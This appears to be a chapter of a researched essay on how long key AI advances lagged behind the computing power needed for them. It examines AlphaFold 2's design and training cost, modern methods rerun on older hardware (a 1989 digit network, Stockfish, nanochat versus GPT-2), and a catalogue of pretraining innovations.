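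## AlphaFold 2, 2020

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, entered it in a blind test in 2020 and won by so wide a margin that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. Training it took about 570 times as much compute as training the diffusion model of the same year, so the date when the computing power became affordable depends heavily on the budget. A large company could have paid for the run years earlier, but a typical university group could not have done so even in 2020.

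### The problem and the blind test

Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. A typical chain has a few hundred links, which biologists call residues, and folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported that about 100,000 proteins had measured structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences.

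A protein folds because of the forces between its atoms, so a computer could in principle simulate the process. Jumper and colleagues wrote that simulation has been difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, partly because it needs too much computation. Using clues from the protein's evolutionary history has been more successful.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, tests the methods every two years. Its organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published, give the entrants only the sequences, and compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four:

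GDT_TS = (P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8) / 4

If 50% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and 97% within 8, the score is 78. As a rough guide to the scale, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds protein-prediction networks and has competed in CASP, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that random predictions score about 20, those with a roughly correct overall shape 50, and those with an accurate one 70. Predictions score above 90 only when the fine details are right.

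DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold and returned in 2020 with a complete redesign. The table compares its results with those of the next best group. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average entry for the same protein, and CASP adds up the z-scores over all the test proteins. The 2018 sums are from the review *Before and after AlphaFold2* and the 2020 sums are from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

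| Year | Measure | DeepMind | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summed z-scores, proteins with novel shapes | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2018 | The same, including borderline cases | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| 2020 | Summed z-scores | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| 2020 | Median error of the backbone, in ångströms | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| 2020 | Error over all atoms, in ångströms | 1.5 | 3.5 |

DeepMind's total score was 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020. These ratios are more useful than the totals, which cover different sets of proteins in the two years. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* labels the 2020 totals as sums of GDT_TS, but its cut-off of −2 makes sense only for z-scores. AlQuraishi reported that AlphaFold made the best prediction for a third of the proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 for 88 of 97 in 2020. The median GDT_TS in 2020 was 92.4, a level he had not expected to see before the late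 2020s.

### What related sequences reveal

Most proteins have relatives in other species that descend from the same ancestor. The sequences of these relatives differ, but they usually fold into much the same shape. A mutation in one of two touching residues may weaken the fold, and a matching mutation in the other may restore it, so residues in contact tend to change together. Researchers look for this pattern in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one related sequence in each row and corresponding residues in each column.

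Suppose that half the sequences in an alignment have a positively charged residue at position 12, and half have a negatively charged one at position 57. If the two positions varied independently, 25% of the sequences would have both. If 45% have both, the excess is

0.45 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.20

and the two residues are probably close together, where their opposite charges attract.

This only works with many sequences. With 100 independent sequences, the expected 25% has a chance error of about 4 percentage points, so an excess of 20 points stands out. With 10 sequences the error is about 14 points, and around 2,000 of the roughly 31,000 pairs of positions in a 250-residue protein would show a 20-point excess by chance. The counts also include indirect links. If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C tend to vary together too. Around 2011, several university groups developed statistical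 models that separated direct links from indirect ones.

Researchers had been trying versions of this idea since the 1990s. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta et al., 2023) says that a shortage of sequences held it back until cheaper DNA sequencing produced enough of them. The CASP results fit that account. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) describes about ten years of almost no progress on novel shapes before 2012. The new methods barely helped in 2014, because most of the difficult test proteins still had too few known relatives. The methods made a clear difference only in 2016.

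By 2018, Jinbo Xu's group and others had begun treating the table of pair signals as an image and processing it with deep networks that used residual connections. The first AlphaFold did the same that year, but for each pair of residues it predicted the probability that the distance between them fell within each of a series of ranges. The program turned these probabilities into an energy function and adjusted the chain step by step to lower its energy until it settled into a shape.

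### How AlphaFold 2 works

Earlier systems reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions, predicted contacts or distances from them, and then ran a separate folding program. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input and outputs the positions of the atoms, so training can adjust every stage at once to make the final structure more accurate. The network also receives a few measured structures of related proteins, called templates, when they exist.

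The first and largest part is a stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer. It works on two tables, one with an entry for every residue of every related sequence and one with an entry for every pair of residues in the target protein. Each entry is a list of numbers. In every block, self-attention runs over the alignment table, and the pair table adjusts the attention weights. Information also flows the other way. The block multiplies numbers computed for residue i by numbers computed for residue j within each sequence s, and adds up the results over all the sequences:

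change in z_ij = a_1i × b_1j + a_2i × b_2j + … + a_ni × b_nj

Here z_ij is the pair table's entry for residues i and j. The sum resembles the count of joint mutations described above, except that the network learns which features of the residues to count.

The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If residue i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 6 from j, then i and j are at most 11 apart. A triangle update enforces this kind of consistency by correcting each pair with information from the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to:

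change in z_ij = a_i1 × b_j1 + a_i2 × b_j2 + … + a_iN × b_jN

The numbers a and b now come from the pair table, and the sum runs over all N residues, each serving as the third corner. A second kind of triangle update uses attention instead of this sum. Both take a lot of computation. The team trained the network on segments of 256 residues. Each segment has 65,536 pairs, and the sum requires about 17 million products for each number stored per pair. Segments of 384 residues, used in the last stage of training, require 3.4 times as many products.

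A smaller network, the structure module, then produces the shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid body with its own position and orientation, and ignores at first that the residues form a chain. The module moves these bodies using invariant point attention, which adds geometry to the usual attention score. With one point per residue, the score is

score_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij − c × |Q_i − K_j|²

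The first term comes from the transformer, and b_ij comes from the pair table. Q_i and K_j are points in space that the network places relative to residues i and j, and c is a learned number. Residues whose points are close together influence each other more. Turning or moving the whole protein does not change the distance between the points, so the network does not need to be trained on the same protein in many orientations to learn its shape.

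The predicted structure then goes back into the network as an extra input, a step called recycling. The network makes four passes in total, so the protein goes through 192 Evoformer blocks. Recycling adds little to the training time because training computes gradients only for the last pass.

The team also trained the network on its own predictions. They first trained a version on measured structures and used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 proteins, most of which had no measured structure. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the high-confidence predictions and 25% from measured structures. They made the task harder for the new network by cutting out random segments and leaving out some related sequences, so that it could not just reproduce the earlier answers.

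### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system, retrained it and measured the loss of accuracy. They found that many mechanisms contribute, and according to the commentary *Starting at Go*, the separate contributions roughly add up to the whole. Recycling improved accuracy markedly, and training on the network's own predictions improved it considerably. Networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update still produced highly accurate structures, though networks with both did better.

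Other parts of the system contributed less to its accuracy. Templates had little effect unless a protein had few known relatives. A final physics-based step corrected impossible bond lengths but did not raise the accuracy scores. For the 2020 test, the team also ran the network several times per protein with different samples of the alignment, but later found that this made predictions eight times slower with almost no gain in accuracy.

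If AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from several ideas that each added some improvement, no single missing idea explains why it appeared when it did. A group with half of those ideas would probably have built a system better than its rivals but well short of AlphaFold 2.

### What the run would have cost in 2016

DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPU. The first stage took about a week and the final stage about four more days. Google quotes a peak of 420 trillion FLOP per second for a board of eight such cores, or 52.5 trillion for each. Eleven days are 950,400 seconds, so at a third of peak speed the run needed

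128 × 52.5 × 10^12 × 950,400 / 3 = 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

This may be too high, because the quoted peak is for low-precision arithmetic. If each core did only as much useful work as an Nvidia V100, which Ho and colleagues considered comparable, the total would be 6.4 × 10^20. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained a later copy of the system in about 50,000 GPU hours, which gives a third estimate of 1.2 × 10^21 if the GPUs ran at a third of the A100's standard peak. The true figure is uncertain by a factor of about three.

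On the highest estimate, 256 P100s, the 2016 chips that trained the transformer, could have finished the run in a month, and the large laboratory's budget allows a thousand. Counting only arithmetic speed, the run was possible in 2012. Nvidia released the GTX 680 that March with a peak of 3.1 trillion FLOP per second, and a thousand of them would have needed 24 days. But the GTX 680 had 2 gigabytes of memory, while the P100 and a TPU core each had 16. The lag for a large laboratory is about eight years counting only arithmetic speed and four years counting memory too.

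These figures assume that the work divides evenly among the chips. DeepMind gave each of its 128 cores one protein segment per step, so a laboratory in 2016 would probably have used 128 P100s and waited two months. In *ScaleFold*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024) found that slow communication and other overheads made it hard to use more chips. After fixing these problems, they completed the first stage in 10 hours on 2,080 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

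A university group was much further from being able to do the full run. Eight GTX 1080s, the best consumer cards of mid-2016, would have needed between about ten months and 2.8 years, depending on the estimate. By September 2020, eight of the new RTX 3090s would have needed between two and a half and eight and a half months. A group limited to eight cards for a month still could not have done it when DeepMind announced its results, so by that measure there was no lag.

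Renting would have changed that somewhat. At Google's list price of about $8 an hour for a board of eight cores, one run would have cost roughly $34,000, which a good research grant could cover once. But the method needed one network to make the extra training examples and another to learn from them, and DeepMind trained five final networks. The alignments also took a lot of ordinary computer time. OpenProteinSet, a public collection of 16 million alignments, took more than four million hours of computation. Its makers wrote that the cost of computing on this scale limited the most advanced research in the field to a few large groups. To train OpenFold, they used DeepMind's published network to make the extra examples, because training their own first would have been too expensive.

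### How much of the run was necessary

OpenFold closely matched the original. On nearly 200 recent proteins, Ahdritz and colleagues measured an average lDDT score of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for DeepMind's network. lDDT measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms, on a scale from 0 to 1.

OpenFold trained for roughly 50,000 GPU hours. After the first 1,500 it scored about 0.82, or 90% of its final 0.911, and after 2,500 it reached about 95%. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 test, though those proteins were probably harder. The compute needed for the breakthrough was therefore about 3% of the full run, or 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP on the highest estimate, which eight GTX 1080s could have done in 31 days.

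A university group could therefore have trained a version in 2016 that would have impressed the field, which gives a lag of about four years. The cards had only half the memory of a TPU core, so the group would probably have had to use shorter protein segments. It would also have missed what the network learns later in training, such as less common local structures and how to correct chemically impossible shapes. Nobody in 2016 knew that most of the accuracy would come so early in training.

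The OpenFold team used this early rise to test how much data the method needs. They retrained the network on smaller sets of protein chains for about 7,000 steps each, picking chains at random in some runs and removing whole categories of shape in others.

| Training chains | lDDT |
|---|---|
| About 132,000 (best score, after 20,000 steps) | 0.83 |
| 10,000 at random | above 0.81 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 |
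| About 6,400, from 10% of the known fold types | 0.68 |
| About 2,000, from 5% of the known fold types | 0.57 |
| 15,400, made up mainly of helices | 0.69 |
| 21,100, made up mainly of flat sheets | 0.71 |

OpenFold, trained on fewer than a hundredth as many protein chains, slightly outscored the first AlphaFold, which had learned from more than 100,000. The comparison favors OpenFold because its test proteins came from CAMEO, an online service whose tests AlQuraishi had described as often too easy. Small training sets also reduce the computing needed to test new designs. The automated search for folding networks described in *AgentFold* (2026) uses 1,000 chains chosen for variety.

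### Structures, sequences and attention

Laboratories deposit the structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which opened in 1971, passed 10,000 entries around the end of the 1990s and reached 100,000 in 2014. Many entries repeat the same proteins, but the archive probably held 10,000 different chains by the mid-2000s, the number OpenFold needed to score above 0.81.

Those early chains would have taught the network less than a random sample of today's archive. Biologists first solved the proteins that were easiest to work with, and the OpenFold runs show that variety matters more than number. Training on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types gave a worse network than training on 5,000 chains picked at random. Still, the archive's size cannot explain much of the delay after about 2010, and by 2016 the archive had already reached most of its 2020 size. An older collection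 cited in the OpenProteinSet paper has about 100,000 PDB structures from before May 2016, while OpenProteinSet covers all 140,000 different chains available in April 2022.

The supply of related sequences was a tighter limit. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when a typical position in the protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond 100. Many of the sequences came from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without growing the organisms in a laboratory. DeepMind's team built one such collection, the Big Fantastic Database, which has 2.2 billion sequences, most of them from sources dated 2017 or earlier. They also used MGnify, a public collection.

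Jumper and colleagues reran the 2020 test without these collections. Removing the Big Fantastic Database lowered the average GDT_TS by 0.4 points, removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. Without either collection, AlphaFold 2 would still have been far ahead of its rivals. But the test may understate the value of the sequences, because the network had already been trained on the full collections. A network trained with the sequences of 2010 would have had much less information, and the CASP results suggest that alignments were good enough for difficult proteins only from about 2016.

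Attention was the other ingredient that came late. Jumper and colleagues say its success in language and image processing inspired its use on protein sequences. A large laboratory had the compute by 2012 or 2016, the sequences by about 2016 and a practical form of attention, the transformer, by 2017. The first networks built to treat rotated objects consistently appeared in 2018. AlphaFold 2 therefore came about three years after the last of its main ingredients, roughly the time a research team needs to combine them.

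### RoseTTAFold

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in a 30-minute talk at the CASP conference in December 2020 and did not say when it would release the details. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, whose own method had come second, set out to reproduce the result from the talk. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas the group took from it: start from the raw sequence alignment, replace convolutions with attention, exchange information between the sequences and the table of residue pairs, refine atomic coordinates with a network that handles rotations consistently, and train everything from input to final structure.

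The group tried many ways of connecting these parts and added a third track, which updates three-dimensional coordinates alongside the sequences and pairs. They called the result RoseTTAFold. On the 2020 test proteins, it clearly beat every method except AlphaFold 2. It was running in public blind tests by 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the talk. *Science* published the paper on the same day in July that *Nature* published DeepMind's. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, as quoted by GeekWire.

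RoseTTAFold needed much less compute per prediction than DeepMind had reported using in the 2020 test, which was several GPUs for days. For a protein of fewer than 400 residues, it took about an hour and a half to search for related sequences, then about ten minutes on one RTX 2080 gaming card. Much of DeepMind's compute was unnecessary, since its later code took about a minute on one V100. According to a blog post from NIH, the US medical research agency, RoseTTAFold required a fraction of the computing power and time that AlphaFold did, but the post gives no figure.

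Memory limits kept the Washington group from training on large proteins whole and restricted the network to the top 1,000 related sequences. They trained on pieces totalling 260 residues instead and averaged the predictions. They list hardware limits as one possible reason for the remaining gap to AlphaFold 2, along with differences in design and DeepMind's heavier use of the network for each prediction.

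Baker's group had the data, the experience and probably most of the hardware before the talk. It closed much of the gap within months of learning which ideas to combine, which is good evidence that most of the improvement had been limited more by knowledge than by compute. But the group was the strongest in the field after DeepMind, and most others would have needed longer.

### Why universities did not get there first

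AlQuraishi blamed much of the delay on how universities organise research. In his 2018 essay he estimated that the academics working on the problem numbered in the low hundreds, compared with about ten people at DeepMind. The academics worked in small, competing groups that kept their methods secret until the CASP results came out, so they shared what they had learned only once every two years.

AlQuraishi gave the 2018 contest as an example, arguing that two groups might have rivalled AlphaFold if they had worked together. Xu's group predicted distances between residues, which carry more information than contacts, but used a simple folding program. Yang Zhang's group had one of the best folding programs but predicted only contacts. AlQuraishi also pointed to university laboratories' lack of well-paid research engineers, because much of DeepMind's advantage came from training large models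 efficiently.

After the 2020 test, he credited DeepMind's success first to the people on its team and then to its organisation. Its researchers were experienced professionals who stayed for years and worked on a single goal, while university groups depend on students and postdoctoral researchers who soon leave and need results under their own names. He also wrote that nobody should underestimate DeepMind's resources.

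Compute may have been a bigger obstacle than the published training run suggests, because that figure leaves out development. DeepMind has not disclosed its development compute, and it may have tried hundreds of designs. If the ratio of development compute to the final run was the same 40 to 1 that Barnett calculated for the transformer, the total was about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A thousand P100s would have needed ten months for that, and eight GTX 1080s more than a century. This is only an illustration, since the ratio comes from a different project, but even a ratio of 4 to 1 would have required far too much compute for a university group.

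AlQuraishi's writing partly supports this reply. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to have found its simple ideas of 2018 without being able to test many alternatives quickly, which took both people and computers. He expected the field to hear about only one polished result, however many approaches DeepMind had tried. He also wrote that computing requirements had slowed his group's work on networks that handle rotations consistently.

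Short trial runs would have reduced the computing needed for the search, but not enough for every group to manage it. A hundred trial designs, at 3% of a full run each, add up to three full runs. In 2016, a company with a thousand P100s could have done that in under a month, but a university group with eight GTX 1080s would have needed eight and a half years. RoseTTAFold needed a shorter search because DeepMind had already shown which ideas worked.

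The computing power needed for development explains the failure of university groups better than that of large companies. AlQuraishi criticized drug companies most harshly. Some of them hold private collections of protein structures that rival or exceed the PDB for certain protein families. They could have paid for the computers and engineers, but he found that they had spent almost nothing on predicting protein structures.

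## Modern methods run on the computing power of earlier years

The feasible dates for residual connections, the transformer, diffusion models and AlphaFold 2 are calculated from the capacity of machines that nobody used to run them. A more direct test is to run a modern method on roughly the computing power of an earlier year and measure how well it does. Researchers have done this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits and with a chess program. A third project, nanochat, instead aims to match the performance of a 2019 language model and tracks how much less the training now costs.

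### A digit-reading network from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Andrej Karpathy (2022), a researcher who helped found OpenAI, believes it was the first practical use of a network trained from input to output with the backward pass. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 grey pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. Training went through the pictures 23 times and took three days on a Sun workstation. The network needed about 64,000 multiply-add pairs to read one picture, so by the method used for AlexNet the whole run came to

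64,000 × 2 × 3 × 7,291 × 23 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP

AlexNet needed more than seven million times as much. Karpathy's laptop repeated the 1989 run in about 90 seconds without using its graphics processor.

Karpathy could not copy the original exactly because he believes the old pictures no longer exist. Instead, he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection, to the old size and used the same number of training and test examples. He also had to guess the starting parameters and some of the network's connections. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits (4.09%), while the original misread 102, so the later gains are best measured from his result. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

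| Version | Passes through the data | Test digits misread | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern output and loss | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW training procedure | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Randomly shifted pictures | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler activation function | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

The 1989 network pushed each of its ten outputs towards +1 or −1 and minimised the squared error. Karpathy turned the outputs into probabilities with softmax and trained with the −ln(p) loss that language models use. The network then overfitted, getting every training digit right but doing slightly worse on new ones. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters a little at each step, helped somewhat. Two remedies for overfitting helped more. Karpathy moved each picture by up to one pixel in a random direction,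 then added dropout along with an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero.

The smaller steps could be due to chance. With about 80 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, the count typically varies by roughly nine either way, so 82, 87 and 72 are hard to tell apart. Karpathy also seems to have judged every change on those same digits, which probably makes the final figure look a little better than it should. Neither effect is large enough to explain the fall from 72 mistakes to 32.

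The last two changes also used more compute. Eighty passes would have taken the Sun workstation ten to twelve days instead of three. At equal training compute, Karpathy's changes removed only ten of the 82 mistakes. He found that extra passes did little for the unmodified network. They helped the modified one because shifted pictures and dropout gave it something different to learn from on each pass.

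More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits and 100 passes, the unmodified rebuild misread 54 test digits (2.74%), and the version with all the modern changes misread 24 (1.25%). Karpathy notes that the larger set would not have slowed the finished network, though someone would have had to pay for the labels. Training would have taken the workstation about three months, because the unmodified network processed five million pictures in that run, 30 times as many as in the original.

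Karpathy did not train a larger network, but he expected that further large gains would need one. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have run out of improvements "without a bigger computer".

### A chess program at 1990s speeds

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches and chooses the move that leads to the best result. It plays better if it examines more positions or spends less of its search on bad moves. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to get about 64% of the score in a match, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2850 when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

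*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimates what computer a modern program would have needed to match Kasparov at chess. The program was Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of one of the strongest chess programs, which scored positions with hand-written rules rather than a neural network. hippke ran it on a modern machine, limited the number of positions it could examine, and worked out which older processors could have examined that many in the same time. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second), and a 100-megahertz Intel 486, on sale in 1994, reached 70.

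MIPS turned out to be a poor measure of chess speed. According to figures hippke posted in reply to a reader, a 1990s Pentium examined about 20 positions per second for each MIPS, and a recent AMD processor about 47. In July 2021, hippke repeated the experiment with measured Stockfish speeds in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time, then that copy played another with half of its own time, and so on. The ratings start from 3302, Stockfish 8's rating on a public list with an average of 22.5 seconds per move.

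| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 136,500 | 2977 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

In this version, a home computer from 1997 could have matched Kasparov. The programs people actually ran on home computers reached his level only around 2006, so better methods made up for about nine years of hardware progress.

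The true date may be earlier than 1997. Interpolation in the table puts Kasparov's level at about 82,000 positions per move. By hippke's figures, a 75-megahertz Pentium of 1995 examined 6,200 positions per second, so it would have needed 13 seconds per move, well within the 22.5 allowed. Matches between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate the difference in strength. For example, the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 was 631 points in the developers' own matches and 379 on a rating list with many programs. If the same bias affected the ladder of slowed copies, Stockfish was stronger at low speeds than the table suggests.

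On the other hand, the 2020 test gave Stockfish 1 gigabyte of memory, which hippke admits was almost unheard of on a 486, but the amount of memory turned out to have little effect on strength. Hippke also warns that the match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few, so the answer can't be much more precise than "the mid-1990s".

### How much of Stockfish came from later computers

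Stockfish 8 could have played on a 1990s machine, but programmers in the 1990s could not have developed it the way its developers did. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that some of the knowledge in chess programs comes from large computers playing huge numbers of games or solving endgames by brute force. He offered prizes for an experiment that would leave this knowledge out or at least measure its influence, because counting it would overstate what human research had achieved.

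Complete endgame tables are the easiest part to measure. The largest take up 140 terabytes, and hippke puts their value at about 50 points. The effect of tuning the program is harder to isolate. Since 2013, volunteers' computers have tested each proposed change to Stockfish by playing tens of thousands of games against an older version. By version 16, the developers could use tens of thousands of processor cores for these tests.

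The same procedure would have been very slow in 1995. At 13 seconds a move, a game with 40 moves on each side takes nearly 18 minutes, so a 75-megahertz Pentium would have needed eight months to test one change in 20,000 games. Games of half a minute per side would have cut this to two weeks, but the program could then have examined only about 4,600 positions per move. According to the table, it would have played at a rating of around 1900, the strength of a good club player, and a change that helps at that level may not help at Kasparov's.

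A companion experiment allows a crude estimate of what this testing contributed. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the compute of Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. If all of this gain came from mass testing and built up evenly, the three years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 8 would account for a factor of about four. At a doubling every two years, that equals four years of hardware progress, less than half of the nine-year gap. This probably overstates the effect of testing, since Stockfish 13 also used a neural network to score positions, but the factor of 32 was measured at modern speeds and may be different at those of 1995.

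Good processors became about eight times faster over the same eight years. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 made up 189 points. That is half of the gap on the independent rating list and 30% of the gap in the developers' own matches, so hippke attributes 50 to 70% of the progress to better methods. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish on the same computer, so the gap was too large to measure.

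### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token of a text. The training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU boards and cost about $43,000, at $8 an hour per board. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy reported in January 2026 that his program nanochat could train an equally good model in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. At $24 an hour for the machine, the run cost $73, about 1/600 as much. He compared the models by CORE, a combined score on 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and the nanochat model scored 0.2585.

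Karpathy credits better hardware, software, learning methods and data, but he did not measure how much each contributed. Steven Byrnes suggested a breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Optimization for the particular hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to 600, and he says he did not check them in detail. Only the hardware factor rests on a published trend. Epoch AI estimates that the FLOP per second a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, which is about sixfold over seven years. "Better learning methods" covers changes to the network and to the training procedure, such as Muon, which nanochat uses instead of Adam for most of its parameters. Optimization covers programs such as Flash Attention 3, which keep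 more of a particular chip busy.

The amount of arithmetic gives a partial check on Byrnes's split, in which methods and data together reduce it by a factor of 40. The project's page, *nanochat*, gives the compute as about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. If the 32 TPU boards ran at a third of their peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second, GPT-2 took 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 68 times as much. The GPT-2 figure is uncertain by a factor of about three, so 68 and 40 are consistent, but the comparison doesn't test how the saving divides between methods and data.

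The later records are easier to interpret because everyone used the same eight GPUs. By 5 February, 8-bit arithmetic, a slightly larger model and bigger batches had cut the time to 2.76 hours. On 4 March a contributor cut it by more than a quarter, to 2.02 hours, just by switching to a training text from Nvidia. According to RepoPilot, a site that generates summaries of software projects, the record fell to 1.65 hours on 14 March. That lowers the cost to about $40, a total saving of more than a thousandfold. The site's summary links the last two records to "autoresearch", apparently an automated search for better settings.

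Many of nanochat's ideas came from an older contest, modded-nanogpt, in which programmers compete to train a GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Some improvements there are not discoveries about learning, such as a 2024 entry, mentioned by Byrnes, that gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the network.

A university group could have had enough computing power to train nanochat in 2016. Eight GTX 1080s running at a third of their peak speed would have completed the 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 20 days. The transformer appeared only in 2017, and GPT-2 almost three years after the GTX 1080. Memory would have been a problem, since nanochat's default settings assume 80 gigabytes per GPU and those cards had 8. Some of the programs that make nanochat fast also work only on recent chips.

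The group would have lacked the training text too. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages that the company Hugging Face picked with a classifier trained on ratings by Llama 3. Llama 3 is a language model from 2024 whose training took far more compute than GPT-2's. Part of the saving from better data therefore depends on later and larger computers, as do the tuned numbers in Stockfish.

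### Running a method and finding it

A successful run at an old level of compute puts an upper limit on the enabling compute. Karpathy's digit network needed no more than about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to reach an error of 1.59%, and later discoveries can't raise that limit. This makes the feasible date firmer than one calculated from a published run. But the number leaves out the compute used during development to find which changes worked and in what order.

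It is reasonable to believe that someone could have found most of the digit network's improvement in 1989, and that a lack of computing power was not what prevented it. Training the five versions from the rebuild to the final network takes 209 passes through the data in total, or about four weeks on the 1989 workstation. If nine out of ten attempts had failed, the search would have taken most of a year on one machine, or about a month on eight. Shifting the pictures by a pixel, the most useful single change, requires no mathematics that LeCun's group lacked.

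The language model is a harder case. Nanochat's quick experiments use a smaller model that trains in about five minutes. On the eight GTX 1080s, each experiment would have taken about 13 hours, and a hundred would have taken almost two months. Karpathy also found that settings tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones, and he advises confirming them at full size. Each confirmation would have taken the 2016 group up to 20 days.

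Experiments on slow computers can also mislead researchers. Karpathy tried replacing the 1989 network with a small vision transformer, a transformer for images, and it did worse with about the same number of parameters and amount of arithmetic. He left out residual connections and batch normalization because they matter only in much larger networks. A researcher who had tested all three ideas fairly in 1989 would have had good reason to drop them. In hippke's experiments, Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much compute for the same strength. Neural networks have the advantage on faster machines, especially those with GPUs.

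The delay between when computers could first run a method and when someone found it is longest when the better method needs no extra computing power. Developers didn't find the right balance between model size and amount of text until 2022, though any machine that trained a model with the wrong balance could have trained one with the right balance. The mistake lasted partly because it did little harm in small runs. Byrnes adds that exposing it took a series of expensive runs with different proportions of model size and text.

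## How common such delays are, and ideas that did wait for compute

Residual connections, the transformer, diffusion models and AlphaFold 2 are a biased sample, because people discuss them for seeming late. The sample leaves out ideas that appeared as soon as computers could run them, which have no delay to explain, and ideas that still need faster computers, which have not had their breakthroughs yet. A fairer test starts from a list compiled for another purpose.

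### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, compiled such a list in 2025 to find out whether limits on access to chips would slow AI progress. He went through the detailed training reports for two openly released language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the reports on three earlier models in the same families. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text. He included an idea only if the developers had used it, no matter how often other researchers had cited it.

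For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of all the training runs reported in the paper that introduced it, as he did for the transformer, and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so a few forward and backward passes are enough to test them. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory between chips, was tested on hardware as fast as about 50 of Nvidia's H100s.

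The compute behind the other 27 grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. At those rates, between the oldest of the 27 (August 2015) and the newest (December 2024), compute grew nearly 6,000-fold and compute per dollar about 12-fold, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. The trend describes the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed.

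Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under either of two strict limits: a cap of eight H100s, or a cap on total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2.

He could find the chips' speed for 23 innovations, and 14 of these used chips with a combined speed of no more than about eight H100s. Of the nine that used more, eight are ways of spreading a large training run over many chips or fitting it into their memory. Nobody had much use for those methods until training runs outgrew a few chips, so they waited for compute almost by definition.

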